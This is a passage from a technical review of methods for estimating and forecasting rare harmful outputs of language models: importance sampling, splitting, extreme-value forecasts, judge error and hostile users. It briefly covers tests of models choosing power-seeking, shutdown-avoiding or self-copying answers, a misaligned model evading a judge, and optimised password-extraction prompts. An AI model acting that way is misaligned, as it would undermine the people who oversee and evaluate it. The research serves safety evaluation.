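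The other method splits each recorded activation into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and one containing everything else. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Suppose the target requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value has a probability of 1 in 10,000. On average, about 6.5 of the real activations will have the unusual first part and 6.5 the unusual second part, but almost certainly none will have both. Combining the parts produces about 43 synthetic activations with both. That is 1 in 100 million, which is the correct probability if the parts are independent. If the target depends on only one part, the method is no better than naive sampling.

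The table shows each method's typical (root-mean-square) error as a factor, calculated from the logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report. A value of 10 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
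| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version had the advantage on the four-layer model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Its typical error there still ranged from a factor of 2.7 to 10.5, depending on the input distribution. Recombining activations improved with more samples only up to a point and remained less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the assumption of independence limited its accuracy.

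These errors are all smaller than a user would see in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring it. They used a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, partly because their scoring rule could not handle an estimate of zero. Someone estimating an unknown probability would have no true values to fit a curve to.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

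Wu and Hilton nevertheless want better methods that do not search for failures, and they use a hash function to explain why. SHA-256 turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. No computer can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would find none and give an estimate of zero. But treating the output as random gives that string a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A neural network might contain a failure whose trigger is just as hard to find. Estimating the probability of that failure would require a similar assumption, which would need its own evidence.

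Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate from the model's activations might help them reduce failures whose triggers nobody can find.

Parulekar and Liu cite 2026 work by Wilson Wu and colleagues on calculating such probabilities without sampling. For wide networks with random weights, the calculation can be more accurate than sampling for the same effort, including for some rare events. The method has not yet been extended to trained language models.

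### When a low estimate costs more than a high one

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Their method moves activations step by step towards the target, scoring each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. For the rarest targets, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and so estimated the probability as zero. Splitting did this much less often. To estimate how common each activation is, they fitted a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. The median loss in tuning was about five times higher with a normal distribution.

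They also proposed a scoring rule that allows estimates of zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If p is the true probability and r the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = r

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimating. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one, and the rule is the one Wu and Hilton used, apart from ε.

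The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it beat splitting at α = 2.

Suppose, for example, that one method's estimates are always six times too high, while another's are four times too high for half the targets and four times too low for the rest. If penalties are scaled so that all targets count equally, the second method scores better at α = 1.5 (1.0 against 1.7, where lower is better), but the first scores better at α = 2 (0.96 against 1.13). An assessor who worries about underestimates could instead double all of the second method's estimates, which would lower its score at α = 2 to 0.76. In this example, adding a deliberate safety factor to the more accurate method works better than using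 a method that happens to overestimate.

The true probabilities in this benchmark are also uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%, which is still smaller than the scatter in the estimates. A more basic problem is that splitting can reach activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu also have no evidence on how well their method works in models with more than four layers.

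### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling can estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a fixed query, but the proposal must itself be a language model. Angell and colleagues make one by altering the tested model's internal activations so that the unwanted behaviour becomes more common. They blend the altered model with the original to keep the proposal close to the original, and choose the settings with the cross-entropy method.

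They sample answers from the proposal and use the judge to identify the harmful ones. They can calculate each harmful answer's weight exactly, since both models give a probability for every token. For example, if each of an answer's 100 tokens is 5% more probable under the proposal, its weight is 1/1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 1/130.

With 1,000 samples per query, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 naive samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling. For probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough, whereas 500 naive samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The method was also at least as accurate as naive sampling in estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

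The comparison is less informative about rarer answers. If a query's true probability is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 naive samples have only about a 10% chance of including a harmful answer. If they include one, the naive estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, or ten times the true probability. Otherwise the estimate is zero, and Angell and colleagues left such queries out of the comparison.

With a method that took less computation to estimate each probability, they could test how much a query's wording matters. Another language model reworded 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to defeat safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. For another, Phi-4's rose from 5 in a trillion, which is too low for naive sampling to confirm,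 to 1.5 in 1,000. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, but naive sampling did find harmful answers sooner with the worst rewordings. The estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a user phrases it differently.

### Unreadable stories and missing words

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from physics that does not need a separate proposal model. The method cuts a finished text at a random point, has the language model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version under a rule that favours extreme scores. The rule gradually becomes stricter, and after many thousands of steps the texts are far more extreme than those the model would normally write. A statistical correction then estimates how often the model would produce such texts unaided.

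Dorman and colleagues tested the new method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. Naive sampling and the new method each generated about 420 million tokens. Naive sampling produced no examples for many of the extreme scores, while the new method covered them and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could. For some of the most extreme scores, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by almost as much as the estimate itself, so they claim only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

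Many of the hardest texts were nonsense. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the formula treats this repetition as a very long word. The model gave such texts a surprisingly high probability, even though nothing like them appeared in its training data.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a proposal model instead. They copy the original model and adjust the copy's parameters in small steps to make the rare event more likely. Because the event almost never happens at first, they guide the training with a substitute score that changes smoothly even when the event does not occur. They also penalize the copy for moving away from the original, which discourages it from learning just one way to produce the event. The training adjusts this penalty according to how uneven the importance weights are. This adjustment is only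 a partial safeguard, because the weights of the sampled texts give no information about kinds of failure that never appear in the sample.

In most of their tests, the rare event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. They chose this event because its true probability is easy to measure. At each step of an ordinary run, the model computes the probability that the token comes next, and the sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance equals the true probability on average. If the probability is 1 in 50 billion at each of 50 steps, the sum is 1 in a billion. Every run contributes to the measurement, even though the token almost never appears. For the rarest tokens, the standard error of the measured probability was about 1%.

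Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation, including training, than naive sampling would need for the same accuracy. On GPT-2, once the proposal was trained, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true probability 95% of the time.

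The two importance-sampling teams report gains of 10 to 20 times and 800 times, but these figures do not show which method is better, because the same method shows a larger gain on rarer events. If Angell and colleagues' method needed no more computation for a 1 in 10 million event than for a 1 in 10,000 event, its gain would rise to at least 10,000 times, but they did not test it on events that rare.

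Yang and colleagues argue that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to build a proposal, and these are hard to find when the behaviour is rare. They also found that the method of Dorman and colleagues produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, because rewriting one text at a time rarely leads to a very different kind of text. Yang and colleagues made that comparison on their own test events, for which an ideal substitute score exists (the probability of the token itself).

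Real failures seldom have such a score. If the failure is that an agent deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal to issue delete commands, most of which would be harmless. In preliminary experiments, their method still worked when the score only loosely matched the failure, but its errors grew as the match got worse. Training the proposal to issue delete commands would also do little to reveal an agent that destroys data by overwriting it.

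Dorman and colleagues' approach may be the easiest for outsiders to apply, because its basic form needs only the texts a model generates. The other two methods need access to the model's parameters, which many developers do not release.

### The judge sets a floor

A program can check for a token without error, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judge, usually another language model. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million answers, it flags the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the estimated rate of harmful answers is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

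Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, rightly or wrongly. If developers removed every harmful answer in this example, the estimate would still be 1 in 1,000.

Broadwater and Broadwater tested their judge on 200 answers that one of them had scored without seeing the judge's labels. The judge and the human agreed on 80.0% of the answers. The human agreed with 81.1% of the judge's failure labels, and the judge flagged 76.0% of the failures that the human found. These percentages imply that the judge also flagged 17 of the 104 answers that the human passed, a false-alarm rate of 16%. The false-alarm rate across the whole experiment must have been far lower, because the judge flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's answers in total. The 200 answers probably included a much larger share of failures and borderline cases than the experiment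 as a whole.

Even a very low rate of wrong flags could have affected the results. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 answer in 3,900, evenly across prompts, those errors would account for all of Gemma's hidden failures. Success in predicting which prompts would fail does not rule out judge error, since a judge may make more mistakes on some topics than on others.

People can review the flagged answers, but in the example above they would have to read about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. A second judge with the same false-alarm rate would greatly reduce this work if its mistakes were independent of the first's, because only 1 harmless answer in a million would then be flagged by both. But two language models may well make the same mistakes.

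Missed failures matter too, especially if the judge always misses the same kind of harm. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that a judge would not recognise.

### From fifty tokens to long tasks

These experiments all studied much simpler behaviour than that of the strongest current systems, which reason at length before answering, use software tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of a single token, Yang and colleagues used texts of up to 50 tokens, and Dorman and colleagues used texts of 100 tokens. Angell and colleagues judged complete answers, but only to single questions and from models that do not reason first.

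Long answers cause the same difficulty for importance sampling as the many random inputs of the traffic simulation, because each token multiplies the weight by another factor. If these factors vary independently by about 10%, they multiply the number of samples needed by about 2.7 over 100 tokens and by about 22,000 over 1,000. A good proposal would have to stay very close to the original model for most of a long task and depart from it only at the few points that lead to failure.

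Checking the estimates would also be much harder. If each run were a ten-minute task, the 100 billion naive runs needed to check a probability of 1 in a billion would take nearly 2 million years of running time. For short texts, the computation needed should not deter a large developer. Dorman and colleagues needed about a billion tokens for their main results. In 2025, Google reported a rate of about a quadrillion tokens a month for its Gemini models, which is a billion roughly every three seconds.

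Angell and colleagues give formulas that extend their method to reasoning models and conversations, but have not tested them. The formula for conversations requires a simulated user to respond to the model, so the estimate would depend on how realistically that user behaves in the rare exchanges that lead to harm.

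## Can a small evaluation forecast the worst case in deployment?

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to people who send billions. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from the small sample to the large one, but it needs a quantity that rises gradually towards failure, and a single answer is either harmful or not. A query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it harmfully, is such a quantity because it can be above zero even if every answer sampled so far has been harmless. In 2025, researchers used it to forecast failures in simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and many of their forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Later work found that such forecasts can be far too low if the evaluation lacks a rare kind of query that occurs in deployment.

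### A line through ten points

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the method, which they developed mostly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has five steps:

1. Draw an evaluation set from the input distribution and measure each query's elicitation probability, p.
2. Give each query the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
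3. Take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, 1 in 500 the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten scores against the logarithm of their rarity.
5. Extend the line to 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The quantity −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the scores lie on a straight line, −log p shrinks by the same fraction each time the queries become ten times rarer. The forecast value of p can therefore approach 1 but never exceed it.

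Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 100 million, and 1 query in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in a million. For this tenfold increase in rarity, −log₁₀ p falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. In the next table, the first two rows come from the evaluation, and the other three are forecasts that extend this pattern.

| Rarity of the query | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
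|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.4 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.5 | 3 in 1,000 |

The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries should therefore be around 4 in 10,000, some 400 times the probability at the 1-in-1,000 level. Extrapolating log p in a straight line would instead give 1 in 100 at the 1-in-100,000 level, certain failure at the 1-in-a-million level, and impossible probabilities above 1 beyond that.

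Using a straight line for the score means assuming that the shape parameter is zero. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with training. When developers train a language model for longer, the average of −log p on its training task tends to fall as a power of the effort. Choosing the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, with n as the effort, so −log p might likewise fall as a power of n. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it.

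Fixing the shape leaves only the position and slope of the line to estimate, but ten scores do not determine the slope well. Even an efficient estimate has a standard error of about a third of the slope. If the 1-in-1,000 level in the example is right and the slope is off by one standard error in either direction, the forecast for 100,000 queries could be as low as 8 in 100,000 or as high as 160 in 100,000.

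### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three kinds of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in deployment. In the example, it is about 4 in 10,000 for 100,000 queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about 1 query in 1.7 billion has a probability above 10%.
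- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In the example, the aggregate risk is about 0.3% for 100,000 queries and 3% for a million. Over 90% of that risk comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so an estimate from 1,000 queries depends almost entirely on the part of the line that extends beyond the data.

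The main test used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote up to 100,000 queries from a single prompt. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, and their base models.

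Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated the exact probability that the model would answer with it, or that it would produce the key word at the right point in the sentence. This takes a single pass through the model. Repeated sampling would have taken too much compute for so many queries, and it could not have measured a probability of 1 in 100 million. The probability of the whole sentence leaves out every other wording of the same information, so it understates the chance of a harmful answer. The probability of the key word is higher, but it assumes that the answer already contains the start of the sentence, so an attacker would have to be able to write that start for the model.

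Jones and colleagues compared the line with a baseline that treats −log p as lognormal, so that the scores follow a normal distribution. The baseline estimates the mean and standard deviation from the whole evaluation set, whereas the line uses only the ten highest scores. The table converts the average errors they report from orders of magnitude into factors.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Lognormal baseline |
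|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |

The baseline does worst on behaviour frequency because a normal tail falls faster and faster. In the example, a normal curve through the same two levels gives a 1-in-100,000 probability only three times lower than the line does, but it makes queries with a probability above 10% nearly 300,000 times rarer.

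The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time. The line tends to overestimate, which is the safer error because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it seems.

The line's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was much larger than a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than two orders of magnitude on average. The line's advantage over the baseline depended on the number of evaluation queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, its average error in forecasts for 10,000 queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.0 for the baseline. With 100, it had no advantage (2.2 against 2.1), probably because the top ten of 100 scores are not far enough into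 the tail.

### Sampled answers and unusual instructions

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically within a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast was off by a factor of about three. When some deployment query had a probability above 50% but no evaluation query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

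These smaller errors do not mean that the method works better on complete answers, because a few hundred samples can measure only fairly large probabilities, which have less room to grow. The key word is also a crude sign of harm, since an answer can contain it without helping an attacker.

The method can also vary the developer's instructions rather than the user's query. Companies that build products on a language model give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you are a patient medical assistant". Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and used them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing the misaligned answer under any system prompt.

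The average error was 5 percentage points for the line and 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 50%, the cases where a developer needs a forecast. The baseline was too low about nine times in ten. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

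### From thousands to billions

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They expect the line to extend to deployments of that size and describe the extra distance on the graph as slight. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000. In the example, the line gives the worst of a billion queries a probability of about 9%, and shifting the slope by one standard error changes this to 1.3% or 25%. That range assumes the line stays straight over six orders of magnitude, which nobody has tested.

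A developer might prefer to extrapolate from ordinary queries instead of searching for failures, because a search can find a failure that is too rare ever to occur in use, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong queries. Extrapolation gives a rough idea of how often failures occur, but it assumes that the unseen queries continue the pattern of the observed ones.

A developer could shorten the extrapolation by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, refitting the line as queries arrive, and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Each forecast would then cover only the next period of use, and the data would come from real users.

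### The same queries in other words

Jones and colleagues suggested that importance sampling could reduce the compute needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. They used the 7,725 queries described in the previous section, which are 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as the deployment.

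They did not fit a line. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is about

1 − F(τ)^n

This is the formula for the probability of at least one failure in n uses, with queries above τ counted instead of failures. The predictions closely matched the results at different thresholds.

This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the evaluation had already sampled most of the range that mattered. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero however large n is. The random split also put rewordings of nearly every original query in both sets, so the deployment set contained almost no new subjects. The experiment therefore supports the estimates for individual queries more than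 it supports forecasts of rare behaviour.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why a forecast from the line goes wrong. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

forecast − actual score = T + C − G

apart from a remainder that is small for tails close to exponential. T is sampling noise, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G comes from rare kinds of input that are missing from the evaluation.

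**Sampling noise.** The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of 1 in 1,000, and the second-highest 1 in 500. Their true rarities vary from sample to sample, but on a logarithmic scale they average about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 650. The top scores are therefore rarer on average than their assigned values, and the gap is largest for the highest score, which makes the fitted line too steep. In the worked example, the resulting forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation is two to three times too high on average. This bias also helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Better formulas for the rarities remove the bias but not the scatter around it, which is the same for every model after adjusting for the spread of its scores.

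The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. This error depends on the model, unlike sampling noise.

**Missing kinds of input.** Suppose 1 query in 10,000 in the worked example is of an unusual kind, such as a question in a rare language, and has an elicitation probability of 10%. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 4 in 10,000. But the deployment will contain about ten, so the highest probability will be at least 10%, about 240 times the forecast. The evaluation's ten highest scores do not show that the forecast is too low.

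The queries that Jones and colleagues used probably gave their method an advantage in this respect. One model wrote all the queries for each substance from a single prompt, so they are likely to vary less than real users' queries.

### Toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts from conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

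With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the highest actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the highest actual probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

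An evaluation of 44 prompts is very small, and other results show that forecasts can be either too low or too high. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, on a broader set of flagged prompts, forecasts of the offensive-word score were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Each deployment was ten times the size of its evaluation. With 5,000 evaluation prompts, the forecasts were also too high for three of four other quantities, such as reply length. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores flatten out near a ceiling while the line keeps rising, but they could not confirm this with further checks.

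A developer therefore can't fix the forecasts by multiplying them all by the same safety factor. The right factor depends on the model, the behaviour and the size of the evaluation, and finding it requires the large test that the forecast was meant to replace.

### Training a model to have a straight tail

If a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that it may be better to change the model than the forecaster. They call their method forecastability training, and it repeats four steps:

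1. Take a large set of inputs and split it at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the highest evaluation scores and forecast the highest scores in the deployment.
3. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the squared error of the forecast.
4. Split the inputs again and repeat.

The main version has two safeguards. Each input can influence the model only in the direction that lowers that input's risk, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

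In their main test on language models, Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and told the model never to reveal it. They defined risk as the probability that the model's reply would begin with the password. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% were far more effective because an algorithm had optimised them against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised prompts, while a deployment of 891 almost always contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum chose these numbers so that the forecast would usually fail.

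The forecast's typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8 on passwords not used in the training. The squared error, which Schwarzer and Niekum report, fell about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the chance of a leak without regard to the forecast, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. Such training can lower every score without changing the shape of the tail.

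Both kinds of training cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. After such a reduction, it hardly matters whether a forecast is wrong by a factor of two or a thousand, so this test provides little evidence about models whose failures remain a practical concern.

A second test used a small agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, and training the agent to perform better reduced it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum corrected each agent's forecasts for the average error seen in training. It then reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for training the agent to perform better.

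A gentler version lets a score that has fallen return to its original value, and discourages training from just squeezing the top scores together. It better tests whether a model can become easier to forecast while staying much the same. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In a harder version of the password game, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4. The error itself, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by only about half in each case. For one set of toxic prompts, the forecast had been off by a factor of about 30 and was then off by a factor of about 4. The toxic-prompt forecasts used the top 50 of 250 evaluation scores, because a line through ten points is often far off even when the tail is perfectly straight.

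### The cost of a better forecast

Training requires risk scores for sets of inputs as large as the simulated deployment, so the method cannot replace a large evaluation the first time. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluations, such as one for each new group of users. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their risk scores for language models covered only the first token of a reply.

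Training can also damage the model. In the first runs on toxic prompts, the penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour was mistakenly applied to the token that opens the model's private reasoning instead of its reply. The models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked afterwards gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most replies consisted of asterisks. Ordinary safety training with the same penalty did the same damage. The method improved forecasts for these broken models by an average of up to 326-fold in squared error, but Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these results as evidence for it. After they corrected the penalty, models trained with the gentler version answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

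Even the gentler version raised the probability of an offensive first word for at least one prompt in each of the 40 new sets of toxic prompts, by up to a factor of ten. But in the set described in detail, the highest probability fell from 3.2% to 0.04%.

### Whether training could hide a risk

A forecast can also become more accurate because the model gets worse. In an early version of the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard that prevents an input from raising its own risk. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, which would look like a success if accuracy were the only measure, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to 55%.

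Accurate forecasts can also be uninformative. On some prompt sets, the original model almost always leaked the password when given its worst prompt. Someone who always predicted certain failure would have had a tiny error on those sets without learning which models or passwords were safer.

Training could also move the failure to where the score does not measure it. For example, a model could learn not to begin its reply with the password but still reveal it a sentence later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each type of 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. Neither the model with forecastability training nor the one with ordinary safety training leaked it in any reply.

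This is good evidence that the training had not just delayed the leaks. But by the 3/n rule, even 8,064 independent replies without a leak would show only that the rate on those prompts is below about 1 in 2,700. The replies also came in groups of four to the same prompt, so the real limit is weaker. There is no similar check on the far lower probabilities that the model assigns to the first token.

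Schwarzer and Niekum also tried five other ways of extrapolating, including different numbers of points and a generalized Pareto fit. In the harder password game, training cut the squared error of all five forecasts by a factor of at least 153, although it had not used any of these methods. The tail had therefore become easier to extrapolate in general, not just with the formula used in training.

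None of these checks covers a kind of input that was absent from training. The method straightened the tail for new passwords and new sets of prompts, but only of the kinds used in training. If the training data contain no questions in a rare language, nothing in training would bring the scores for such questions into line with the rest. A straight tail may even be less informative after this training than before, because the developer produced the straightness by training on known kinds of failure.

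## What happens when inputs change or someone searches for the failure?

A failure probability depends on both the system and the distribution of its inputs. Intel and IBM disagreed about the Pentium flaw because they assumed different uses of the same chip, and a forecast can be far too low if users send a kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. When the input distribution changes by a limited amount, a simple bound shows how much the failure probability can rise. That bound doesn't help when someone finds an input that causes a failure and repeats it. Developers therefore also search for failures, try to prove that none exist within stated limits, or estimate the failure probability on a much broader range of inputs.

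### At most C times as frequent, at most C times as likely

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use. Suppose that no input becomes more than C times as frequent, so Q(x) ≤ C × P(x) for every x. For a deterministic system, adding up over the inputs on which it fails gives

failure probability in use = ΣQ(x) ≤ C × ΣP(x) = C × failure probability in testing

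For a system with random outputs, each term also includes the chance of failure on x, and the bound is the same.

If a system fails on 1 input in a billion in testing, and no input becomes more than a million times as frequent in use, it fails on at most 1 input in 1,000 in use. It reaches that limit only if every failing input becomes a million times as frequent. If the shift in inputs is unrelated to the failures, the failure probability may hardly change.

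The 3/n limit from clean tests grows by the same factor. If C is 100, supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 3 million clean tests instead of 30,000.

Finding C is the hard part. If questions in a rare language rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the mix of questions within each language stays the same, C is 100. For long inputs, C can be large even when each part changes little. In a simple model where words occur independently and each can become 10% more frequent, a 100-word query can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as frequent.

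An input that had no chance of appearing in testing has no finite C at all. Engineers can set such inputs aside and assume the worst about them. If inputs that became more than C times as frequent make up a share δ of use, and p is the failure probability in testing, then

failure probability in use ≤ C × p + δ

With the earlier figures and a δ of 1%, the limit is 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the unfamiliar inputs.

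### An attacker who repeats one input

Suppose an attacker knows an input x on which the system always fails, and sends only that input. The probability of x rises from P(x) to 1, so C must be at least 1/P(x). Because x is one of the failing inputs, p is at least P(x). C × p is then at least 1, so the bound does not rule out a failure probability of 100%.

The only protection is then how hard x is to find. If one input in a billion causes a failure, random guessing takes a billion attempts on average, but attackers can use the same shortcuts as engineers, such as the learned predictor of Uesato and colleagues. An attacker also needs to succeed only once and can then share the input with others.

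### A few hostile users among many

Most services have both ordinary and hostile users. If hostile users send a fraction η of the queries,

overall failure rate = (1 − η) × ordinary rate + η × hostile rate

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume that ordinary users hardly ever cause the failure, so the overall failure rate is roughly the share of queries that are hostile (η) times the failure rate on those queries. In their experiments, a language model played the hostile users and got a harmful answer in 5% to 25% of its attempts, depending on the stage of the conversation. If 1 query in 1,000 is hostile, the overall rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000.

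A determined user can succeed easily even when the overall failure rate is low. If each hostile attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one, even if the service as a whole fails on only 1 query in 10,000.

To estimate the rate with fewer samples, Wang's team used multilevel splitting. Their score came from the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether text is safe. Some answers above the final threshold are harmless and some harmful ones fall below it, so they corrected the result using labelled examples:

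P(harmful) = P(above the threshold) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of answers above the threshold that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that are above it. If 1 answer in 5,000 is above the threshold, precision is 60%, and recall is 75%, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 6,250.

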